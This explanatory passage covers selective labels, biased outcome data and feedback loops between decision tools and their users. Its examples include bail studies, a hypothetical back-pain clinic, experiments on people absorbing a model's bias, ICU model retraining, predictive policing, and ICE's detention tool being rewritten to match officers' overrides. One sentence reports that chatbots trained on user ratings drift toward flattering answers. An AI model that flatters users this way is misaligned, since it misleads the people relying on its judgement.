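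In a medical example from Garg, Balachandar and Pierson, a doctor decides whom to test for a disease, and only the people tested have a result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this problem is common wherever decisions screen people in or out. Even though the back-pain clinic can follow up every patient, it sees only the result of the treatment each one had, so nobody knows how someone who had surgery would have done with physiotherapy.

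### Learning from strict and lenient judges

Differences between decision-makers can fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank has a second, more lenient loan officer, who accepts 80 of 100 applicants, of whom 12 default. If the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, the two groups should differ only by chance. The lenient officer's results then apply to both groups, and the range of possible default rates narrows from 6–46% to 12–32%.

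The bank can also use the lenient officer's records to test a model. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this called contraction. It would start with the 80 people the lenient officer accepted, whose outcomes are all known. The model rejects the 20 it rates as riskiest, leaving 60, the same number that the strict officer accepts. If 4 of those 60 defaulted, compared with 6 of the strict officer's 60, the model's selection was better at the same acceptance rate. The comparison uses only observed outcomes, but it tests the model after the lenient officer has removed 20 applicants. It also can't evaluate a policy of accepting 90.

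Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions, in which a judge chooses whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), they showed that algorithms can outperform some judges at reducing reoffending. Other researchers have since extended the approach to immigration detention.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied bail decisions in New York City. They compared judges who handled similar cases but differed in leniency, and used a model to choose which additional defendants to jail, a method called contraction. In one simulation, following the model reduced crime by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court.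 Contraction alone could not produce these totals, because the model would also release some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done.

The approach assumes that cases are assigned to judges nearly at random, that some judges are more lenient than others, and that judges are trying to prevent the outcome the researchers measure. When judges have other aims, the approach faces what *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls the "omitted payoff problem". A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk or may be pursuing some other aim.

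Bail is a favourable case because the law restricts what judges may consider. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the New York study, says the risk of failing to appear is the only legal basis for release decisions in non-felony cases there. Admissions and hiring have no comparable restriction. A model that predicts students' grades better than a selection committee might still make worse choices by the committee's standards if the committee was also looking for future researchers.

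Even in bail decisions, judges don't all make the same mistakes. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors when they predict defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A correction that treated all judges alike could make some decisions worse.

*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* also uses the near-random assignment of New York judges. Algorithms trained only on released defendants can discriminate if the recorded information differs systematically between white and Black defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. The researchers found that they could remove this discrimination and also make the predictions more accurate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues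 that gives evaluation under selective labels a firmer statistical basis.

### Filling in the missing cases

An organisation can also collect the outcomes it is missing. The bank could accept 10 of the 40 rejected applicants at random. If 3 of them default, the best estimate is that 12 of the 40 would have defaulted, giving 18 defaults among all 100 applicants. A sample of ten gives only a rough estimate, and the bank loses money on each default. A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, and a clinic can't send patients for operations they clearly don't need.

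The clinic could randomise treatment only for borderline patients, for whom doctors consider both treatments reasonable. It would then learn nothing new about patients whom every doctor treats the same way. Standard statistical corrections have a similar limit because they assume that every kind of case has a real chance of receiving a label, which is false if experts always reject some kinds.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using experts' agreement to fill in missing outcomes. If every loan officer would reject a certain kind of applicant, the developer records those applicants as defaults. The paper recommends learning from such labels when there is reason to believe that the agreement comes from expertise. At St George's, where selectors shared a prejudice, the same method could have labelled the applicants they were prejudiced against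 as unsuitable.

Asking several experts to judge every case has the same weakness. It shows where they disagree and averages out some individual errors, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method for filling in missing labels depends on assumptions nobody can verify. A developer can at least try several methods and see whether the recommendations change.

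### Outcomes can be biased too

An outcome can be misleading even when it is available for everyone. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that every type of label can be biased. One label it mentions is the cost of a patient's care, used to estimate how much care the patient needs. A patient who struggles to get an appointment may have low costs despite needing a lot of care.

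Suppose the back-pain clinic records patients as recovered if they do not return within a year. Patients who need an interpreter may stay away because booking an appointment is difficult. A model trained on this outcome would predict that conservative care works especially well for them and recommend fewer referrals. Using this biased measure of recovery in place of the doctors' biased decisions would produce much the same gap in referrals.

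Giving a model more information can worsen the effect of biased data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a developer should use all the data available. Suppose 20 in every 100 released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood and only a quarter in the second. The records will show 10 rearrests per 100 defendants in the first and 5 in the second. A model given the neighbourhood will rate people in the first as twice as risky. Without that information, it will underestimate everyone's risk but correctly treat the two neighbourhoods alike.

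A developer can't detect this bias from ordinary records alone. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, a difference between groups may be real or may come from biased labels, and telling which may require a carefully designed experiment. Comparing the label with another measure of the same outcome can sometimes help. The clinic could telephone a random sample of its patients, with interpreters where needed, and ask whether they can walk without pain. If patients recorded as recovered often say they can't, and more so in one group, the label is biased.

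### Measuring people's errors directly

A developer can also measure a bias and build it into the model. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the best average result came from learning people's errors on tasks where the researchers already knew what those people wanted. The clinic could do something similar by giving its doctors invented cases on which independent specialists agree. It could also use pairs of cases that differ only in whether the patient needs an interpreter, much as Collier changed only an applicant's race and sex at St George's.

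If the doctors refer the same invented patient 20 percentage points less often when the record mentions an interpreter, the developer has an estimate of the bias and can adjust the model's predictions for it. The adjustment works only if doctors make the same error in the test as they do at work. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption and call it strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks. Doctors who realise they are being tested may also be more careful than usual, which would make the measured gap too small and leave part of the bias uncorrected.

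## Does bias grow when a system and its users learn from each other?

Doctors' bias may change while they use a decision-support tool, because people also learn from the systems that learn from them. A developer who adjusts a model for its doctors' measured bias assumes that the bias stays the same. In a judgement loop, a system changes how its users judge cases and then learns from their changed judgement. In a records loop, decisions based on the system's output change the data used to retrain it, even if nobody's judgement has changed.

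At the back-pain clinic, a doctor who sees the tool recommend few referrals for patients who need an interpreter may come to believe that surgery rarely helps these patients, and next month's model will learn from that belief. A patient may also recover because the tool prompted an early referral, and the record then makes the patient's original symptoms look harmless.

### How people pick up a model's bias

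*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people in total. In the main task, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy photographs, so they knew the right answer, which was "more sad" for exactly half of the sets.

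The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on their 5,000 answers. The model classified 65.3% of new sets of faces as "more sad", a bias about five times as large.

The researchers suspected that inconsistency in people's answers caused the increase. When labels are only loosely related to the pictures, a model can match more of them by leaning towards the commoner answer. To test this, they trained the model on other sets of labels:

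| Labels used in training | Correct labels | Bias in the labels (points) | Bias of the model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Right answers with a few switched | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight lean | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The model in the bottom row classified every set as sad. Like the interview model that excluded group B, it turned a slight bias in noisy decisions into a rule.

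Next, 50 new participants judged 150 sets alone and showed no overall bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the model's answer differed from theirs.

The more important result is that participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the model's, rose from 50.7% "more sad" in the first 50 sets to 61.4% in the last 50. Participants had started to judge faces as the model did, which is different from deferring to it. A clinic could keep a tool's recommendation out of the training data by asking doctors to record an opinion before they see it, but those opinions would still reflect what the doctors had absorbed from earlier recommendations.

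### Whether the source is a person or a computer

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the model. A second group studied the first group's answers, then called 54.8% of new sets "more sad", not significantly more than the first group did. A third group saw the second group's answers. In two further versions, the researchers told participants in one that the model was a person and in the other that the people were an AI.

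| Source of the answers | Description given to participants | Rise in "more sad" answers (points) | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | AI | 6.4 | 33% |
| Model | Person | 3.9 | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

Participants were far more willing to change an answer when they thought they were dealing with an AI, whether or not the advice came from one. Their own judgement shifted most when the answers came from the model and they were told so. But the model's bias was about 15 points and the human partners' only about 5, so the experiment doesn't show that people would learn less from a person who was as biased and consistent as the model.

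### Accurate systems improve judgement

People also learn from accurate systems. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three programs in turn: one that was always correct, one that overestimated by about 25 points, and one that made large random errors in both directions.

After working with the overestimating program, participants' estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, up from 0.6 at the start. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up studies where people spent longer with one program. The two programs influenced participants equally, though participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

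Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed white men. Before and after seeing some of these pictures, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, but it did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

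The paper describes a "snowball effect", but its experiments cover only one pass through the feedback loop, in which bias passed from people to a model and then to other people. Nobody retrained the model on the second group's judgements. The participants were online volunteers making quick judgements about images, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

### What later experiments add

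Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, studied how people make decisions after an AI stops advising them. Participants classified invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to which colour of cell was more common. They judged 60 samples with advice from an AI that made systematic errors, then 25 without advice. In an earlier study with a similar task, Vicente and Matute had found that people kept making the AI's errors after the advice ended, although they could do the task well on their own.

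In the new experiments, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time picked up less of its bias than people who read that it was right 80% of the time, although the statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. Even so, in the third experiment, people with AI advice made more errors than people who worked alone. A warning on the clinic's tool might therefore reduce the spread of bias without stopping it.

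In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to pick character traits that fitted photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes removed and even reversed the original bias, but they influenced choices less strongly. A system that reinforces what its users already believe may therefore influence them more than one that corrects them.

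These studies support the finding that people acquire bias from a system, but neither repeats the faces experiment or retrains a model on what people have learned.

Cheng and colleagues found that users prefer flattering answers, so companies that train chatbots on users' ratings could also complete a judgement loop. Users would have trouble noticing. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* reports that participants in that research rated flattering and non-flattering models as equally objective.

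### The arithmetic of amplification

A simple model shows what several rounds might do. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real system. Let *h* be the users' bias. A system trained on their judgements has a bias of *kh*, and users then move a share *w* of the way from their own bias towards the system's. Their next bias is

*h* + *w*(*kh* − *h*) = *h*(1 + *w*(*k* − 1)).

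If *h* is 3 points, *k* is 2 and *w* is 0.2, the bias grows to 3.6 points after one round and 4.3 after two. It stays the same if *k* is 1 and shrinks if *k* is below 1. The table compares a system that keeps its original bias of 6 points with two systems that a developer retrains every round.

| Round | Retrained, *k* = 2 | Never retrained | Retrained, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
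| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |

The fixed system also makes its users more biased, but their bias can never exceed the system's 6 points. Retraining removes that limit, because the system's bias grows along with theirs. The first two columns are identical after one round, so a single-round experiment, such as Glickman and Sharot's, can't show which path a real system would follow.

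In practice *k* and *w* would change. In the faces experiment, *k* was about 5, but it could not stay that high as people's bias grew, because the largest possible bias in that task is 50 points. Once people's bias reached 20 points, *k* could be at most 2.5. As for *w*, participants who spent longer with the overestimating dots program moved about a fifth of the way towards its bias.

The formula also leaves out people's ability to correct themselves. The first participants in the faces experiment began with a bias of 6.7 points, which fell to an average of 1.9 in later rounds without any advice. If users lose a fifth of their bias in each round through their own experience, the growth factor of 1.2 becomes 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the bias slowly shrinks. Doctors who find out how their patients fared may correct themselves in this way, but recruiters have much less to learn from because they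 hear nothing more about the applicants they reject.

### When a helpful prediction spoils the records

In a records loop, a model can get worse because it helped people. Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, staff step up treatment, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now show dangerous signs followed by survival. A model retrained on enough of these records will underestimate how dangerous the signs are.

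In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated what they call "label inversion", using the records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. They trained a model to predict death, then changed the recorded outcome for a chosen share of the patients whose deaths it had correctly predicted, as if staff had saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process over ten periods.

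The lowest share they tried was 5%. After one retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Because the researchers had set the model to catch 90% of deaths, the decline appeared as lower specificity, which fell from 0.44 to 0.27, meaning that false alarms rose from 56 to 73 in every 100 survivors. Most of the decline came in the first two or three retrainings, after which performance roughly levelled off.

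Vaid and colleagues also assumed some neglect in producing these figures. They recorded a bad outcome for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, as if staff had given them too little attention. Deaths among patients who look healthy are very hard to predict, so this assumption probably accounts for part of the loss. The researchers say retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

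One model can also distort the data used to build another. When warnings about kidney injury prevent some deaths, they change the records later used to build a mortality model. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a mortality model built from such records lost 8 to 15% of its specificity in the published version of the simulation.

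Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections. One gives the model a label for patients whose predictions staff acted on, and the other removes those patients from the training data. Neither fully restored performance, and removing patients also leaves fewer examples of those the model needs to recognise. Both methods require a record of which predictions staff acted on, and Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start keeping one immediately.

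The simulation used data from real patients, but the researchers set the model's effect on their care by choosing how often staff would act and succeed. The results show that retraining could do serious damage under plausible conditions, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Retraining did help in the Perth admissions study, where nobody acted on the forecasts.

When a model is retrained on records that its own predictions have influenced, whether those predictions settle can depend on how staff respond. Suppose 40 in 100 patients with certain signs would die under ordinary care, and intensive care would halve that. The hospital gives intensive care whenever the predicted risk is at least 35%, and retrains the model only on data from the latest period. The first model predicts 40%, so patients get intensive care and 20 in 100 die. The retrained model predicts 20%, so patients get ordinary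 care and 40 in 100 die. The next version predicts 40% again, and the predictions keep alternating for as long as the hospital retrains this way.

Suppose staff increase care in proportion to the predicted risk, so that a prediction of 40% prevents 20 deaths in 100 and a prediction of 20% prevents 10. Successive predictions are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, eventually settling near 26.7%. This stable prediction is still lower than the risk patients would face under ordinary care, so staff give less treatment than they did at first.

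### Predictions that make themselves come true

Some predictions cause the outcome they predict. pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea* reports researchers' warning that models that predict patient outcomes can produce "harmful self-fulfilling prophecies", even when their predictions are very accurate.

Suppose 60% of older patients at the back-pain clinic recover with surgery and 30% recover without it. In the past, half of them had surgery, so 45% recovered overall. The developer trains a model to predict recovery from age and symptoms but leaves out which treatment each patient had. The model predicts a 45% chance of recovery for older patients. The clinic then offers surgery only to patients with a predicted chance of at least 50%, so older patients no longer get it and only 30% recover. After retraining, the model correctly predicts a 30% chance for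 them.

The clinic's new data would not reveal a mistake, although 30 more patients in every 100 would have recovered with surgery. The model may even appear to have improved. If younger patients still have surgery and 80% of them recover, the gap between the two groups has grown from 35 points to 50, so the model can more easily rank patients by their chance of recovery. pharmaphorum notes that hospitals usually monitor this ranking ability, called discrimination, which would miss the harm.

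Accuracy after release is therefore hard to interpret. It can fall because staff prevent the deaths a model predicts, or rise because a model's predictions lead staff to withhold a treatment that works. In both examples, the developer needs to predict what would happen to the patient under a specified treatment, not just what will happen.

### Predictive policing

Police forces use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols, based on past crime records. Officers usually discover more crime in areas with more patrols, and that crime then enters the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied this loop with a mathematical model based on drawing coloured balls from an urn.

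Imagine one patrol, two areas and an urn. The urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every morning, somebody draws a ball to decide where the patrol goes, then puts it back. If the patrol finds a crime there, that person adds another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, it is certain that practically every patrol will eventually go to B, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. This happens because more visits to B produce more recorded crimes there, which lead to more visits.

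Ensign and colleagues then used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, to simulate how patrols would be split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on those estimates, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but in the simulation it ended up with all of them. The researchers also simulated a year with PredPol, a commercial program. Its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right shares.

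Crimes that residents report can limit the feedback loop, because reports don't depend on where police patrol. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the Oakland area with more crime about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, that share rises to about 78%. These figures assume that residents in both areas report crime at its true rate, which the researchers acknowledge is doubtful.

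They also propose a correction that doesn't require changing the software. Before updating the model, the operator discards a larger share of the crimes police discover in areas they visit more often. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but police make 900 visits to one and 100 to the other. They find a crime on 10% of visits, so they record 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The operator discards 90% of the records from the first area and 10% from the second, leaving 9 from each. With this correction, the simulated shares moved to the true crime rates. The method can't help with an area that police never visit, and it may fail if officers are quicker to record an offence in one area than in another.

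This work is also a simulation, so it doesn't measure what happened in any city that bought the software. It shows that a simple rule for sending patrols produces the loop, even without any prejudice among the officers.

### Where a loop ends up

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes:

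| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward next time | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The information recorded about a person | A repaid loan raises a credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
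| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns only about applicants who received loans |

One system can have several of these loops at once. The clinic's refusal of surgery to older patients creates an outcome loop, and patrols that find crime only where they go create a model loop. Pagan and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask whether a loop stabilizes, and whether the resulting state is desirable, than to label it positive or negative.

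One simulation of a website began with 1,000 users, split almost evenly between two groups. Users who received no recommendation left, and each replacement was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The second group shrank from 504 people to 89 and then stayed at about that size.

In another of their simulations, the website initially underestimated the second group's interest in an item. Its records of users' clicks gradually corrected the estimate, and the bias disappeared. These records measured people's real interests, whereas in the first simulation the people whose behaviour could have corrected the system had already left.

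Field evidence on either kind of loop is scarce. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Records loops are harder to observe because few hospitals record which predictions staff acted on, and without that information nobody can separate the model's effect from other changes in care. The immigration detention tool that US officials rewrote to match officers' overrides is a rare case where records from real use show people's decisions changing a system.

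## What happened when US immigration officers' overrides reshaped a detention tool?

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release people it may deport. In January 2014, officials changed the tool's scoring so that it would disagree with officers' decisions less often. They made the changes by hand, without a learning algorithm, but they treated officers' decisions as the standard, as a program that retrains on observed choices does. Because the tool runs on written rules, researchers could later see exactly which numbers changed.

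Immigration detention is civil, so its lawful purpose is to stop people from absconding or endangering others, not to punish them. ICE developed the tool after an official review of detention in 2009. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), the Obama administration expected officers to favour detention and hoped a standard recommendation would nudge them towards leniency.

### How the tool scored people

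Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the tool's rules in *Manipulating Risk*, using documents that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, released after a lawsuit. The tool calculates two scores from an officer's interview and existing records. In the first version, the public safety score rose with a person's criminal history. For example, a recent traffic conviction added 2 points, and a drink-driving charge added 7 even without a conviction. The flight risk score rose with signs that somebody might abscond and fell with ties to the community, such as living with close family.

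The tool sorted each score into low, medium or high, then looked up the combination in a grid. The four possible results were release under supervision, detention with the option of paying a bond to leave, detention without bond, and "supervisor to determine", which meant the tool made no recommendation. Release generally required a low level on both scores. A supervisor made the final decision and had to write a reason for any override.

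### What supervisors overrode

The best early figures are in *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. It covers 228,095 decisions from the tool's first 17 months.

| Tool's recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Detained, bond allowed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 98.0% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
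| Detain, bond allowed | 64,892 | 66.2% | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| Release | 1,558 | 16.2% | 17.1% | 66.7% |
| None | 41,971 | 41.9% | 28.6% | 29.5% |

Supervisors overrode the tool 49,861 times, in 21.9% of all cases, and 87% of those overrides made the outcome harsher. Nearly all the harsher overrides removed the option of bond. The tool itself recommended release in fewer than 1% of cases.

The 21.9% override rate includes cases in which the tool made no recommendation, so supervisors had nothing to override. Without those cases, the rate is 26.8%. If supervisors had made the same decisions with a program that always recommended detention without bond, whatever the facts about the person, they would have overridden it in only 13.8% of the remaining cases. That is about half the real tool's rate, even though the program would have assessed nobody's risk, because an override rate measures only how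 often users agree with a tool.

### The edits of January 2014

In January 2014 ICE headquarters sent its field offices a memo about new scoring. Headquarters expected the changes to "strengthen alignment" with the agency's priorities and with officers' actual decisions, so supervisors would need fewer overrides.

Evans and Koulish show that the edits went in both directions. Officials doubled the points for a recent conviction for possessing most drugs, from 2 to 4, and halved those for petty theft. They lowered the threshold for a high public safety risk from 12 points to 9, but gave more weight to a person's family and home. They also changed the grid. Two invented people show the combined effect:

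| Person | Result in 2013 | Result after the edits |
|---|---|---|
| No criminal record, lives with close family at a settled address | Supervisor to determine | Release |
| Drink-driving charge and recent traffic conviction (9 points), medium flight risk | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |

The harsher edits followed supervisors' habit of detaining people with criminal records. Evans and Koulish found no sign that these edits were based on evidence of new crimes by people the tool had rated low-risk and ICE had released. They had asked the department for the data behind the risk factors, weights and edits, but received nothing that showed where the tool's logic came from.

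The edits also changed which decisions needed an explanation. In 2013, a supervisor who denied bond to someone with a high public safety score usually had to give a reason. After the edits, the tool recommended denying bond to most of these people, so only a supervisor who wanted to offer it had to give a reason.

ICE told the inspector general that overrides had fallen to 7.6% of cases in January to August 2014, and credited the changes it had made in August 2013 and January 2014. The share of cases without a recommendation also fell, from 18.4% to 15.7%, so fewer recommendations can't explain the drop in overrides. Among cases with a recommendation, the override rate fell from 26.8% to about 9%. The review breaks down overrides by type only for the earlier period, so readers can't tell which types became less common.

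The DHS inspector general objected that ICE's measures of the tool's quality mostly checked whether officers completed the assessment and whether its recommendations matched decisions they would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many people absconded after the tool recommended their release, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had decided not to release. ICE replied that it had never meant the tool to predict judges' rulings, and that some overrides were "not only expected, but even desirable". That reply is reasonable about judges' rulings, but a flight risk score should estimate the likelihood of absconding.

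### Measuring bias from disagreement

Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool, many of them almost identical. They compared how often officers dissented when the tool rated someone a low security risk and when it rated someone a high risk. They call a higher rate of dissent in low-risk cases "punitive bias", reasoning that officers who want more detention will object mainly to low ratings.

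Low-risk and high-risk cases also differ in other ways, such as flight risk and the workload of the office handling them. To allow for this, Koulish and Calvo used a standard method from economics, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap in dissent into two parts:

gap = (*x*_low − *x*_high) × *ρ*_high + (*ρ*_low − *ρ*_high) × *x*_low.

Here *x* stands for the average features of the cases and *ρ* for how strongly officers' dissent responds to those features. The first part is the gap that would remain if officers responded the same way to both groups. The second part, which the recorded features can't explain, is the measure of punitive bias.

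| | Version 2.3 | Version 6.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent in low-risk cases | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| Dissent in high-risk cases | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Part explained by the cases | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| Part attributed to punitive bias | 4.7 | 9.9 |

(A figure caption in the paper appears to swap the 17.8% and the 20.3%, which makes both gaps look smaller.) Dissent fell in both groups and almost disappeared in high-risk cases. Koulish and Calvo find more punitive bias in the later version but caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

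The gap could also have widened because the tool's recommendations changed, even if officers had become no more punitive. Version 2.3 recommended bond for many people with a high public safety score, while supervisors usually wanted to deny bond. Much of the 17.8% was therefore probably dissent in favour of harsher treatment, which the measure counts as lenient. By version 6.3, the tool recommended denying bond to these people, so officers who favoured detention no longer had reason to disagree with it.

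Changes within a single version are more informative because the scoring stayed the same. Under version 2.3, officers' disagreement with the tool fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the November 2012 election. This drop came before the January 2014 scoring edits, so those edits can't fully explain the overall decline in disagreement. Officers may have got used to the tool.

Under version 6.3, dissent rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. On 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump, who was campaigning for tougher immigration policy. Officers dissented from 43.5% of low-risk ratings the next day and 53.1% the day after, compared with an average of 26% over the 44 days around the announcement. The paper's regression gives a much lower average for the same period, 7.4%, so the direction of the jump is more reliable than its size.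 If the endorsement caused the jump, a model retrained on that week's decisions would have learned officers' reaction to political news as information about risk.

### Changes ordered from above

The February 2015 edits had a different origin. In November 2014, President Obama had announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had entered the country illegally since the start of that year. The internal guide that Evans and Koulish cite presents the new recommendations alongside these priorities, though Koulish and Calvo interpret the edits as a further concession to officers.

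Illegal entry after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points to the flight risk score, and 9 points were enough for a high rating. A history of absconding no longer counted. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone. Officials made one lenient change, reducing the score for most traffic offences to zero. Version 6.3 was introduced after these edits, so its lower rate of dissent can't be attributed to the 2014 changes alone.

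On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the tool's possible recommendations. The department said this brought the tool into line with President Trump's executive order against "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. ICE also cut by two-thirds the number of cases the tool referred to supervisors without a recommendation. The tool then recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

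An ICE spokesman stressed that officers always make the final decision, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. It is hard to tell from yearly totals whether the change affected those decisions, because other policies changed too. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York area, reports that the new administration's policies brought a surge of low-risk people into custody, which would have raised detentions whatever the software recommended.

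Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity in time, which looks for a sudden jump in outcomes when a rule changes. People arrested just before and just after 5 June should have been similar, so the software probably caused any jump on that date, provided nothing else changed then. The chance of release, either outright or on bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%.

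Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool now made that recommendation far more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release. They deferred to the tool mainly when it recommended detention. Hausman suggests that this may be because ICE officers answer to supervisors, unlike judges who decide on bail.

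Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of simultaneous changes to the flight risk scores. The data also lacked nationality and race, so the study can't show whether some groups were harmed more than others. Hausman had worked extensively with ICE's data as a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union, according to the *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), but the finding is based on an abrupt change that appears in the agency's own records.

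In 2014, officers' decisions changed the tool's recommendations, and in 2017 a change in the recommendations altered officers' decisions. Together, these effects would form a feedback loop, but nobody has shown a complete cycle at ICE, because the 2017 change came from a presidential order rather than from overrides. The episode shows that an agency can carry out a major policy change by editing software. Hausman argues that such changes may need to be as transparent as any other policy change.

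ICE was still using the tool in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, when it released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining, or about 3%, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, a summary of a later inspector general's report. In a sample of 266 of those releases, 190 lacked a sufficient written justification. Like the earlier 7.6% rate, a 3% override rate does not prove that the tool is accurate, particularly when officers must give a written reason only if they depart from its advice.

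### Telling a fault in the tool from a bias in its users

Koulish and Evans (2022) conclude that officers' punitive use of detention defeated the attempt at reform. But some of ICE's overrides exposed real faults in the tool. The most common cause of early overrides was expedited removal, a procedure for deporting certain people without a hearing. The tool was recommending bond for these people, even though they are subject to mandatory detention. Supervisors kept correcting it, and by August 2013 ICE had changed the tool to recommend detention for them automatically. These overrides were right, and could be checked independently against the law.

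Drink-driving, the second most common cause, had no such solution. Some field offices detained everybody with a drink-driving charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. Supervisors were applying conflicting local policies, so no single set of scores could have matched them all. Even if one had, that would not have shown that the people these policies covered were dangerous.

Overrides also fail to reveal faults that users don't want to correct. Evans and Koulish found that the tool wrongly placed some people with removal charges related to domestic violence under mandatory detention, although Congress had left those charges out of the law. Supervisors overrode only 2% of recommendations to detain without bond in the first 17 months, so the override records would have shown little sign of this fault.

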